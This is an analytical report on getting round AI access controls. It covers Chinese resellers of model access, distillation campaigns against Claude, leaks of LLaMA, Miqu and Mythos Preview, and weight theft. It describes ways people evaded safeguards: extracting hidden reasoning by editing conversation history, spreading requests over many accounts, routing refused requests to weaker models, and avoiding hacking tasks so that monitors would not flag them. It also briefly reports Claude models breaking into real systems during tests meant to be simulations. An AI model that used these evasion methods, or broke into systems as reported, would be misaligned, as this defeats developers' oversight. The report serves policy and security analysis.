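In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at CISPA, a German information security centre, tested what such resellers supply. They call the resellers "shadow APIs". They began with papers that two major AI conferences had accepted in 2024. Among those with published code, 92 projects sent requests to a language model through an API, and 21 of these used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same resellers, which led them to more resellers, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. They ended with 17 resellers and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in places such as China.

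The figure of 21 in 92 is a share of projects worldwide, so the share among Chinese teams was probably much higher. But the figure isn't a bypass rate, because a team that wanted an American model and gave up would have left no code for the researchers to find, and a team that used an official account through a VPN would have looked like any other customer.

Zhang and colleagues ran performance and identity tests on only three of the 17 resellers, between September and December 2025. They chose these three because they were popular and covered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They tested eight models from each reseller, none of them Claude models, for a total of 24 reseller-model combinations, or endpoints. They compared each endpoint with the same model bought officially.

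Researchers checked which model each endpoint was running by sending it a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) gave answers that matched a different model from the one advertised. The method was right 96% of the time on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, so errors can explain very few of the eleven mismatches.

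| | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints that failed the identity test | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Average loss of accuracy, mathematics and science | 9.8 points | 2.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Average loss of accuracy, medicine and law | 17.0 points | 15.7 points | 14.8 points |

In four of the eleven swaps, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one on sale. But GPT-5, OpenAI's most advanced model in the test, seemed to be genuine at only one of the three resellers. At the other two, the answers looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model. This identification may be partly wrong, because the supposed GPT-5 lost only 2 to 8 points on a difficult mathematics test, and a model that small should have done far worse. The resellers may have sent some requests to GPT-5 and others to a cheaper model.

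The widest gap was on a set of US medical licensing questions, where Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Qian cites this result as evidence that resellers swap models, and writes that the researchers audited all 17. But the figure comes from only three resellers, all of which passed the identity test for this model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real Gemini with its step-by-step reasoning switched off or cut back to save money. The three also scored almost identically, which may mean that they bought from the same supplier, though the researchers say they can't establish the cause from the scores.

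The price of an endpoint had no detectable relation to its quality. Some of these resellers charged the official price or more, and one charged about seven times Google's price for an older Gemini model.

Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers, and four of the 17 had closed by April 2026. Nobody knows why they closed, but a customer who had built a product or an experiment on one of them had to start again elsewhere.

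Buyers also give up privacy, because the reseller can store every question, answer and piece of code that passes through its server. In May 2026 Qian could not confirm that resellers were systematically selling these records. According to 안, Anthropic had evidence by September of one sale, to the Chinese AI company SenseTime, which used the records to train a model.

Buying access from a reseller takes little skill and usually costs little, but the access is unreliable, the reseller may be logging it, and the model may not be the one advertised. A purchase therefore doesn't always count as a successful bypass of restrictions. If the three resellers were typical, roughly half of the people who thought they were using a particular model would have been right. Casual customers may not notice or care. A group that needed the newest model for a cyberattack would care a lot, but it could test the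 model as the researchers did, and websites already offer such tests. Poor quality is therefore a bigger obstacle for casual customers, whom developers worry about least.

### The size of the market in autumn 2026

Nobody has counted the customers, but several reports from September and October 2026 indicate roughly how many sellers there are. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models. According to 안, the report estimated that there are between thousands and tens of thousands of resellers nationwide. IANS repeats only the upper end of that range.

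Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 servers in eight days of scanning, and the count later passed 80,000. The number of businesses could be far smaller, because one reseller can run many servers and a programmer may set one up for personal use. The servers were spread over 457 hosting networks, none with more than about 11% of them, so no single hosting company could shut down much of the trade by closing accounts.

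In one cluster of 304 servers in the United States, Team Cymru also looked at who connected. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong did so. If the other servers were equally busy, a rough total would be:

4,000 addresses ÷ 304 servers ≈ 13 addresses per server

13 × 80,000 servers ≈ 1 million addresses

The true figure could be several times higher or lower. One address can represent a whole office or a small reseller with thousands of customers, and one person can use several servers. Team Cymru also did not choose the cluster to be typical. Still, a million is about 0.1% of China's internet users, well below even the lowest estimates of the share who get past the Great Firewall. It would be a much larger share of the country's programmers, who are the main customers. As with Instagram, the national figure may greatly overstate how well the block works on people who want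 the service.

The people who connected uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days, or more than 400 megabytes per address per day. Coding agents, which repeatedly send large parts of a program to the model, could produce that much traffic, although a few automated users may account for most of it. Transfer stations have made access much easier, so if awkward access was one reason Chinese programmers used AI less than Americans in 2024, the gap may since have shrunk.

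### Who enforces the block

The Chinese government enforces the Great Firewall within its own borders, where it can inspect traffic, remove VPNs from app stores, order companies to delete advertisements and put sellers on trial. Anthropic can do none of this in China. It can close accounts and refuse customers, but it has no power over Taobao, Alipay or a reseller in Haidian.

The Chinese government could act against resellers, but according to Qian it has little wish to keep developers away from American models. Transfer stations are technically illegal, because Chinese rules require AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Most go unpunished, although larger businesses face more risk, and Taobao has no reason to be stricter than the government. Qian suggests that censors care most about preventing collective action, and that a chatbot answering one person at a time threatens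 them less than a foreign social network.

Official pressure on ChatGPT made it harder to find but did not end the trade. By 2025, ChatGPT was the only American model the government had explicitly banned, after state media accused it of spreading misinformation about Xinjiang and Taiwan. Claude sellers on Taobao could put the model's name in their listings, but ChatGPT sellers offered a "book" about ChatGPT for a few renminbi and settled the real sale in a private chat. After censors acted against this in April 2025, customers had to search for version names such as "o3".

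The government became less tolerant of resale during 2026, mainly because it worries about data leaving the country. In June the Ministry of State Security warned developers that some resellers leak or sell their customers' data, and advised them to choose authorised platforms (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). Two weeks later the state-run China News Service published *AI中转站，面临整治“风暴”* ("AI transfer stations face a clean-up 'storm'", 2026). In September the internet regulator opened an inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two companies that Anthropic had accused of secretly passing their users' requests to Claude. The reports of a flourishing market in October suggest that none of this had yet hurt the resellers much.

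A determined state campaign could do far more to suppress the trade. The resellers' servers are abroad, so their customers' traffic has to cross the Great Firewall, and customers pay through Chinese apps. If the state treated transfer stations as it treats VPN sellers, the trade would probably shrink to something like that of the airports, which survive by staying obscure.

China's low circumvention rates are therefore partly due to the government policing its own population, so they are a poor guide to restrictions the local government doesn't support, such as an American company's block on China. The rates are a better guide where the local authorities want the restriction too, as the US government presumably would if somebody in the United States were selling access to a model that helps make biological weapons. Police, courts and payment companies could then all act against the seller.

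Unlike a censor, Anthropic runs the model and can shut it down for everyone. Posts about Fable 5 appeared on Chinese social media as soon as Anthropic released it in June 2026, but the worldwide shutdown a few days later cut off the resellers too.

### Qian's conclusion and Anthropic's reply

Qian concludes that blocking access "rarely stops determined users". In her view, each new control makes access harder, which creates a profitable market for anyone who can make it easier again. Anthropic added phone, card and identity checks in turn, and suppliers emerged to get around each one. She compares this with the VPN trade that grew up around the Great Firewall. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also argues that restrictions can fail to stop determined developers, and adds that they can harm legitimate ones.

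Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, told WIRED that the company enforces its policies with a range of evolving detection systems, including identity verification, and has worked to detect and disrupt the proxy networks that supply China. The company stepped up detection again in July, after the reports about Ant and ByteDance, according to *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026). Aciman did not say what share of attempts the company stops, so his reply doesn't contradict Qian's argument.

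Qian's evidence has a similar gap. She shows that access is easy to buy, but she has no figures on people who tried and failed, or who considered the risks and chose a Chinese model. The controls have not raised the price, since resellers charge less than Anthropic does. But resellers' customers face worse answers, lost privacy and services that vanish. These drawbacks probably deter companies with secrets to protect more than they deter students.

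She also argues that terrorists could plausibly use the same methods as Chinese developers to reach a frontier model without being traced. Resellers weaken the safeguards that depend on knowing the customer. Anthropic sees only the reseller's account, so it can't tell who sent a dangerous request, and closing the account doesn't stop the sender. A person can also spread a harmful project over many accounts so that each request looks innocent. But safeguards that respond to the content of a request still apply, because the request goes to Anthropic's servers and Claude refuses the same requests from a reseller's account as from any other.

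A reseller can also sell only the models its accounts can access, and ordinary accounts do not have access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks and fraud to weapons development. All the cases involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of distillation. However, the report covers only a selection of the most notable cases, and Fable was on public sale for only about the last three months of the period.

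## Copying a model through its outputs: the distillation campaigns against Claude

Most people who buy resold access to Claude want help with their own work. According to Anthropic, several Chinese AI companies used the same kind of access for distillation, collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Those models keep what they learned even after Anthropic closes the accounts, so a temporary gap in a regional block can have lasting effects.

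### How distillation works

A developer sends a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks, to a strong model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It then trains a weaker model of its own (the student) on the pairs of prompts and answers. Each pair adjusts the student's weights slightly so that it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. After many examples, the student also does better on similar tasks it has never seen. The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student tries a task several times, the teacher scores the attempts, and training reinforces what the student did in the best ones.

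Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is the most useful material for a student model because it shows how the teacher reached the answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"; 许, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. With only summaries of the reasoning, the score was 71.8%. Partly for this reason, Anthropic gives customers only summaries, so distillers try to trick Claude into revealing the full reasoning.

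Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that distills somebody else's model saves much of the time and money it would need to develop the same abilities itself.

Distillation trains a student model with its own weights, so the competitor does not get the teacher's. The competitor still needs a reasonably good model to start from and the computing power to train it. The student may also perform worse than the teacher. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote in April 2026 that models distilled in secret "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

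A distilled model does not inherit the safeguards of the model it copies. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over.

### The February 2026 disclosure

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

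| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Reasoning, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading, and politically safe answers to sensitive questions |

The average account did not do very much:

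16 million exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A programmer with a coding agent could send that many requests within days, so a single account might not look suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

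Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in sync, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts to particular researchers there. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans, and detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

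The statement doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these attributions. Other American companies made similar accusations that month. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, reported that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, and that Google described attempts to extract abilities from Gemini. These companies compete with the Chinese developers, so they have an interest in accusing them, but they have separate records.

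The accused companies said little, at least at first. Fortune's report the next day, Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026), contains no reply from any of the three and notes that Anthropic had announced no lawsuit. Many people online mocked Anthropic, which had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a case about downloading pirated books for training. That case is relevant to whether distillation is fair, but not to whether the campaigns took place.

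Qian argues that Anthropic, and later the White House, wrongly treated the proxy networks as built by a few laboratories for distillation. She says the laboratories were only some of the customers of a much larger resale market. Anthropic's own evidence partly supports her, since one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of how much effort the three companies put into distillation.

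### The White House memo

Kratsios's memo of April 23, 2026, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. It committed the government to share information with American AI companies, to help them develop defences and to explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require the government to publish a list of offenders and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

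Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, mocked a promise merely to explore measures. He expects government action to have little effect because the campaigns are an offshoot of a profitable trade with many other customers. He thinks targeting particular companies is more promising, but doubts that Washington would risk its relations with Beijing to do it. In June the US government held off on adding more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist.

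### Larger campaigns later in 2026

The campaigns grew after the memo. In June Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, using more than 25,000 accounts. By September it had raised the count. Its report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gives totals for five of them.

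| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba accounts for about 80% of the roughly 190 million exchanges in the table, similar to MiniMax's share in February. But the companies' totals cover different periods, and DeepSeek's daily average in July was more than half of Alibaba's. Some of the DeepSeek and Moonshot traffic consisted of requests from their own customers that the companies passed on to Claude. The totals are therefore not a count of training examples, although Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the customer exchanges.

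When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Another company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different method of extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the company then built a larger campaign on the few methods that had worked.

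### How much the campaigns contributed

American officials suspected distillation well before Anthropic's disclosure. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Newsday.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese developers' strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies valued the data but don't show how good their models would have been without it.

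The advisory's account of DeepSeek also contains an error. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its V3 and R1 models. GPT-5 and the two Claude models came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period and more than six months after R1. Only later updates of V3 or R1 could have used any of their outputs.

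Just Security, which favours sanctions on the distillers, wrote before the advisory that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular company. That still seems right. Anthropic also has an interest in a high estimate of distillation's role, because it supports American limits on chip exports to China. It argues that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends significantly on abilities taken from American models, which would make that progress weaker evidence that the limits have failed.

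The distilled data probably did help, because companies are unlikely to collect data on this scale without some benefit, and Anthropic says it got significant gains in its own tests with fewer exchanges. To measure how much it helped, a Chinese developer would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data and publish both results.

### Whether the countermeasures worked

In October 2026 Anthropic reported its first large success, with early evidence that new measures had cut the data that distillers harvested by about 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). This figure refers to tokens of Claude's reasoning, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

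Some of the measures block specific tricks. Distillers often edited the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning, so Anthropic stopped API accounts created after August 31 from doing this with certain models. Classifiers also block attempts to extract the reasoning, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%, and Anthropic has charged for the blocked requests since September 24. According to 许, the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic.

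Distillers could still collect a lot of Claude's output after the reported cut. If Alibaba's exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain over three months, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. The comparison is rough because the reported reduction is in reasoning tokens, not exchanges. Distillers can also still collect ordinary answers and summaries, which were enough for a student model to score 71.8% in Anthropic's test. Anthropic can measure only the campaigns it detects.

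*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) argues that a distiller can readily evade detection models by spreading its requests over many accounts, and proposes changing how a model samples its answers instead. Ordinary users see no loss of quality, but models trained on answers collected through many accounts did worse on mathematics and coding tests. The American agencies similarly advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

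Good safeguards on one model may send distillers to another. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, but Fable's safeguards prevented this. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Fable's safeguards protected Fable but didn't stop Zhipu from distilling hacking skills from other models.

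### Counting organisations instead of people

The relevant measure for distillation is how many of the companies able to train a strong model obtained Claude's outputs, not the share of China's population that gets past Anthropic's controls. Anthropic's seven companies and the agencies' six include eight distinct companies, among them most of China's best-known model developers. If, hypothetically, a dozen Chinese companies had wanted Claude's outputs, at least two-thirds would have succeeded. Nobody has published a list of companies that tried and failed.

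Friction also deters organisations less than individuals. A company can pay staff to get around the restrictions and keep trying through thousands of failures, as the 12,000 test requests illustrate.

This also applies outside distillation. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers in blocked countries covert access to American models. Many of the researchers were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The operator was back within days. Anthropic's biological safety classifier worked better than the account ban, and had blocked requests for help with a grant application on making a virus spread more easily. But the platform also got around the classifier, by using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

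If a company that distills an ability publishes its model's weights, as DeepSeek does, the ability also reaches people who would never have found a reseller, including DeepSeek's many users in Russia and Iran. Just Security cites an analysis that found other Chinese laboratories were also adopting distilled abilities through open-weight releases and published techniques. A forecast for this kind of bypass therefore depends on whether at least one capable company gets through and publishes its weights, and a low success rate among everyone else would change it little.

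Restricting a model to a small group of approved users has worked better against distillation. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempt to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. The public Fable models may offer a partial way round this restriction, since Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. The agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on significant amounts of data from Fable 5. If Anthropic is right that general reasoning carries over, some of what makes Mythos dangerous could pass to a student model through Fable's harmless answers. A distiller would probably need answers from Mythos itself to copy the hacking skills that Fable's safeguards block, and would therefore need an authorised user's help or login.

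## Leaks through authorised users: LLaMA, Miqu and Claude Mythos Preview

In at least three cases since 2023, a restricted AI model seems to have reached outsiders through people with legitimate access. The outsiders got the weights in two of these cases, and in the third they gained use of a model that its developer still controlled.

### LLaMA, March 2023

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models it planned to offer to AI researchers, Fortune (2023) reported. The models came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Meta considered each application separately and was willing to approve people in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Successful applicants received the weights themselves, under a licence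 that prohibited commercial use.

A week later, on March 3, somebody posted a link to the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so no single server has to hold it. By the next day, one user had the smallest model running on his own machine, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. Somebody also asked Meta, on the company's GitHub page, to add the torrent link, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

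Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the company still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. The spokesperson did not say who had posted the files. An approved researcher may have shared them, or someone may have lied to get approval.

Meta tried to limit the spread by sending GitHub a copyright complaint on March 20 about a project that helped people download the models. In the complaint, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), Meta said that most copies of the project infringed in the same way, so GitHub acted against the whole network of 403 repositories. This made the files harder to find through GitHub, but the torrent did not depend on GitHub.

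In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive that the leak was regrettable but predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had tried to stop them from sharing the files, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead. They suspected that Meta had little reason to guard the weights, because its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. Meta's later conduct fits this suspicion. After the leak, it said it would keep its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023), and in July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

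### Miqu, January 2024

The French company Mistral AI publishes the weights of some of its models and keeps others for paying customers. Around January 28, 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named "miqu-1-70b" on the hosting site Hugging Face. An anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. The model's quality surprised people who tried it. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4, then the strongest in the world.

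Some users guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantisation stores each parameter with less precision, so the model fits on a cheaper computer but loses some quality. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 for a few customers. A watermark is a hidden mark that can show where a copy came from. Mensch did not say whether it had helped Mistral trace the leak.

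Mensch edited the model's page to suggest that the uploader "might consider attribution", and Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. About a year later, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* page still had the files and Mensch's edit. Other users had built new models from the files. The page for one of these, *miquliz 120b GGUF* on Hugging Face, has a warning that the model is based on a leaked asset and has no licence.

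Mistral had little reason to worry about the leak because the model was old, the company was preparing better ones, and giving models away was part of its business. Neither Miqu nor LLaMA therefore shows how well a company can protect weights that it considers dangerous. Both leaks do show how fast copies spread, since each model was circulating on the day of the first public link, before the developer had responded.

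### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview dangerous from the start because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It announced the model on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to its partners in Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum began using it the same day. Bloomberg's source, a person familiar with the matter, supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

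One member of the group worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group reached Mythos using this person's credentials and information from an earlier data breach at another company. The reports don't say whether the contractor had permission to use Mythos or only other Anthropic models. The source also claimed that the group had access to more of Anthropic's unreleased models.

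The group used Mythos regularly for two weeks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story on April 21. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that the group did nothing worse than build simple websites. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had no access to the model at that point. Like most of the Beijing students with a free bypass tool, the members did not use their access for what the authorities feared. But according to SiliconANGLE, they avoided hacking tasks partly so that they wouldn't be detected. Fear that Anthropic would notice may therefore have restrained people whom its access controls had failed to stop. Because they avoided those tasks, a monitor looking for hacking requests would also have had little reason to flag them.

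Anthropic confirmed on April 22 that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It had found no sign that the activity extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results since, so the public account still comes mainly from Bloomberg's source.

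It is also unknown whether anyone else got in. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, argued that if a random online forum could reach Mythos, then China already had (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). His worry is reasonable, since an intelligence service could recruit a contractor or steal a password, but he inferred it from one group that was lucky and had an insider as a member.

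In June the US government reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used a known method to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of the next Mythos model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

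### The number of people with access

Lindner considered the leak close to inevitable. Project Glasswing had around 50 partners, but they included companies as large as Apple, Google and Microsoft, so he estimated that thousands of people could use the model, each of whom added to the chance of something going wrong.

If each of n people has the same small chance p of leaking in a given year, and they act independently, then:

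chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table assumes that p is one in a thousand. This number is invented, since nobody has measured it.

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

To keep the risk of a leak among 1,000 people below 5% a year, each person's chance of leaking would have to be no more than about one in 20,000 a year.

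These assumptions are crude, because some people have far more reason to leak than others and colleagues influence one another. A developer can also lower p by vetting people, logging what they do and marking each copy. But it is hard to dispute that the risk of a leak rises as more people get access, and developers tend to widen access over time. In June 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

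Friction, which accounts for much of the Great Firewall's success, hardly applies to authorised users. They already have the login or the file, and passing it on takes minutes. Loyalty, a contract or fear of getting caught holds them back. Fear was probably weak in the LLaMA case, because a torrent on an anonymous message board is difficult to trace and Meta was not keeping a dangerous secret. It should be stronger for an employee of a Glasswing partner, because the developer can log their requests.

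As far as anybody knows, the three leaks also came through outside organisations or applicants rather than the developer's own staff. A developer chooses and supervises its employees, but has much less control over whom a customer or a contractor hires.

### Why a leaked file is worse than a leaked login

The approved LLaMA researchers and Mistral's early customers held copies of the weights, but Glasswing partners can only send requests to Mythos, so they cannot pass on the model itself.

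A developer can act quickly against the misuse of a login by closing the account or switching off the model. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model, a source familiar with the company told Nolan. Meta could not switch off the leaked copies of LLaMA, and its complaint to GitHub came 17 days after the leak and affected only that website.

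Once weights leak, anyone who finds them can also use them, so one uploader was enough to leak LLaMA, however many researchers kept their word. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution think tank, told CyberScoop that the leak had produced the worst possible result, because the public still had little access while every determined malicious user could get the model.

A developer may be slow to notice an intruder, though. The Mythos group had access for at least two weeks, and it isn't publicly known whether Anthropic had noticed before Bloomberg contacted it. Even a company with complete records can overlook incidents in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns a different problem, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests meant to be simulations. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three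 incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

A developer can carry out such a search for a hosted model because the requests passed through its systems, whereas nobody has a record of what people did with LLaMA. But closing an account doesn't take back what the intruder already has, such as a list of software flaws or answers saved for distillation.

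### The thefts nobody has reported

The leading American companies have a much better record than LLaMA and Miqu would suggest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and neither its weights nor those of any later flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google are known to have become public. There also seem to be no public reports of stolen weights as of early December 2026. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the US security agencies' September advisory on Chinese companies was about distillation. The Chinese companies would have had less reason to distil the models if they already had the weights.

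Anthropic has had other security failures. Before Mythos was announced, a lapse at the company exposed details of the model in a publicly accessible database. In April 2026, US Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned the company about leaks of its source code, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). Source code is the human-written software around a model, and is of little use for running the model without the weights.

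Two incidents in October 2026 were similar in this respect. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that the intruders had not reached the weights, source code or customers' conversations and that Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

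The incidents may mean that companies guard their weights more closely than their other secrets. That would make sense, because few employees need to copy the weights, and the files are so large that moving them out of a data centre should attract attention. The incidents also show that both outsiders and insiders can get more access than the companies want them to have.

The clean record is good evidence that nobody has published the weights of a leading model, because people would notice a public leak. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has secretly stolen them. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the company might not notice the theft, and it might choose not to disclose a theft it did notice. A government that had stolen a model would also want to keep using it quietly.

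A rough calculation shows how little the silence can prove. Suppose that, before looking at the record, somebody put the chance of a secret theft at 20%. If half of all such thefts eventually became public, the absence of any report would lower the chance to about 11%:

(20% × 50%) ÷ (20% × 50% + 80%) ≈ 11%

If only one theft in ten became public, the chance of a theft would still be about 18%. The starting figure is arbitrary, but whatever it is, the less likely a theft is to become public, the less anyone can learn from not having heard of one.

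### Running a stolen model

Anyone who had the leaked LLaMA weights in March 2023 still needed technical knowledge and good hardware to run them. The user who got the smallest model working the day after the leak needed about 22 gigabytes of video memory, close to the limit of the best gaming graphics cards then on sale.

A model needs at least enough memory to hold its parameters. At the usual two bytes each, Miqu's 70 billion parameters would take up 140 gigabytes, more than any home graphics card can hold. The leaked copy was quantised, which reduces the space each parameter takes up. Its three versions were between 25.5 and 48.8 gigabytes, small enough for a well-equipped hobbyist to run.

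Frontier models are far larger. Industry estimates put Mythos at about 8 trillion parameters. Anthropic has not confirmed this. If it is right:

8 trillion × 2 bytes = 16 terabytes

8 trillion × 0.5 bytes ≈ 4 terabytes, after heavy quantisation

The best AI chips have roughly 200 to 300 gigabytes of memory each, so even the compressed version would need 13 to 20 of them just to store the parameters. A thief would also have to know how the parameters fit together, and might have to write software to run the model. Few people who downloaded such a file could do anything with it, but companies can rent that many chips, and a large company or a state could easily obtain them.

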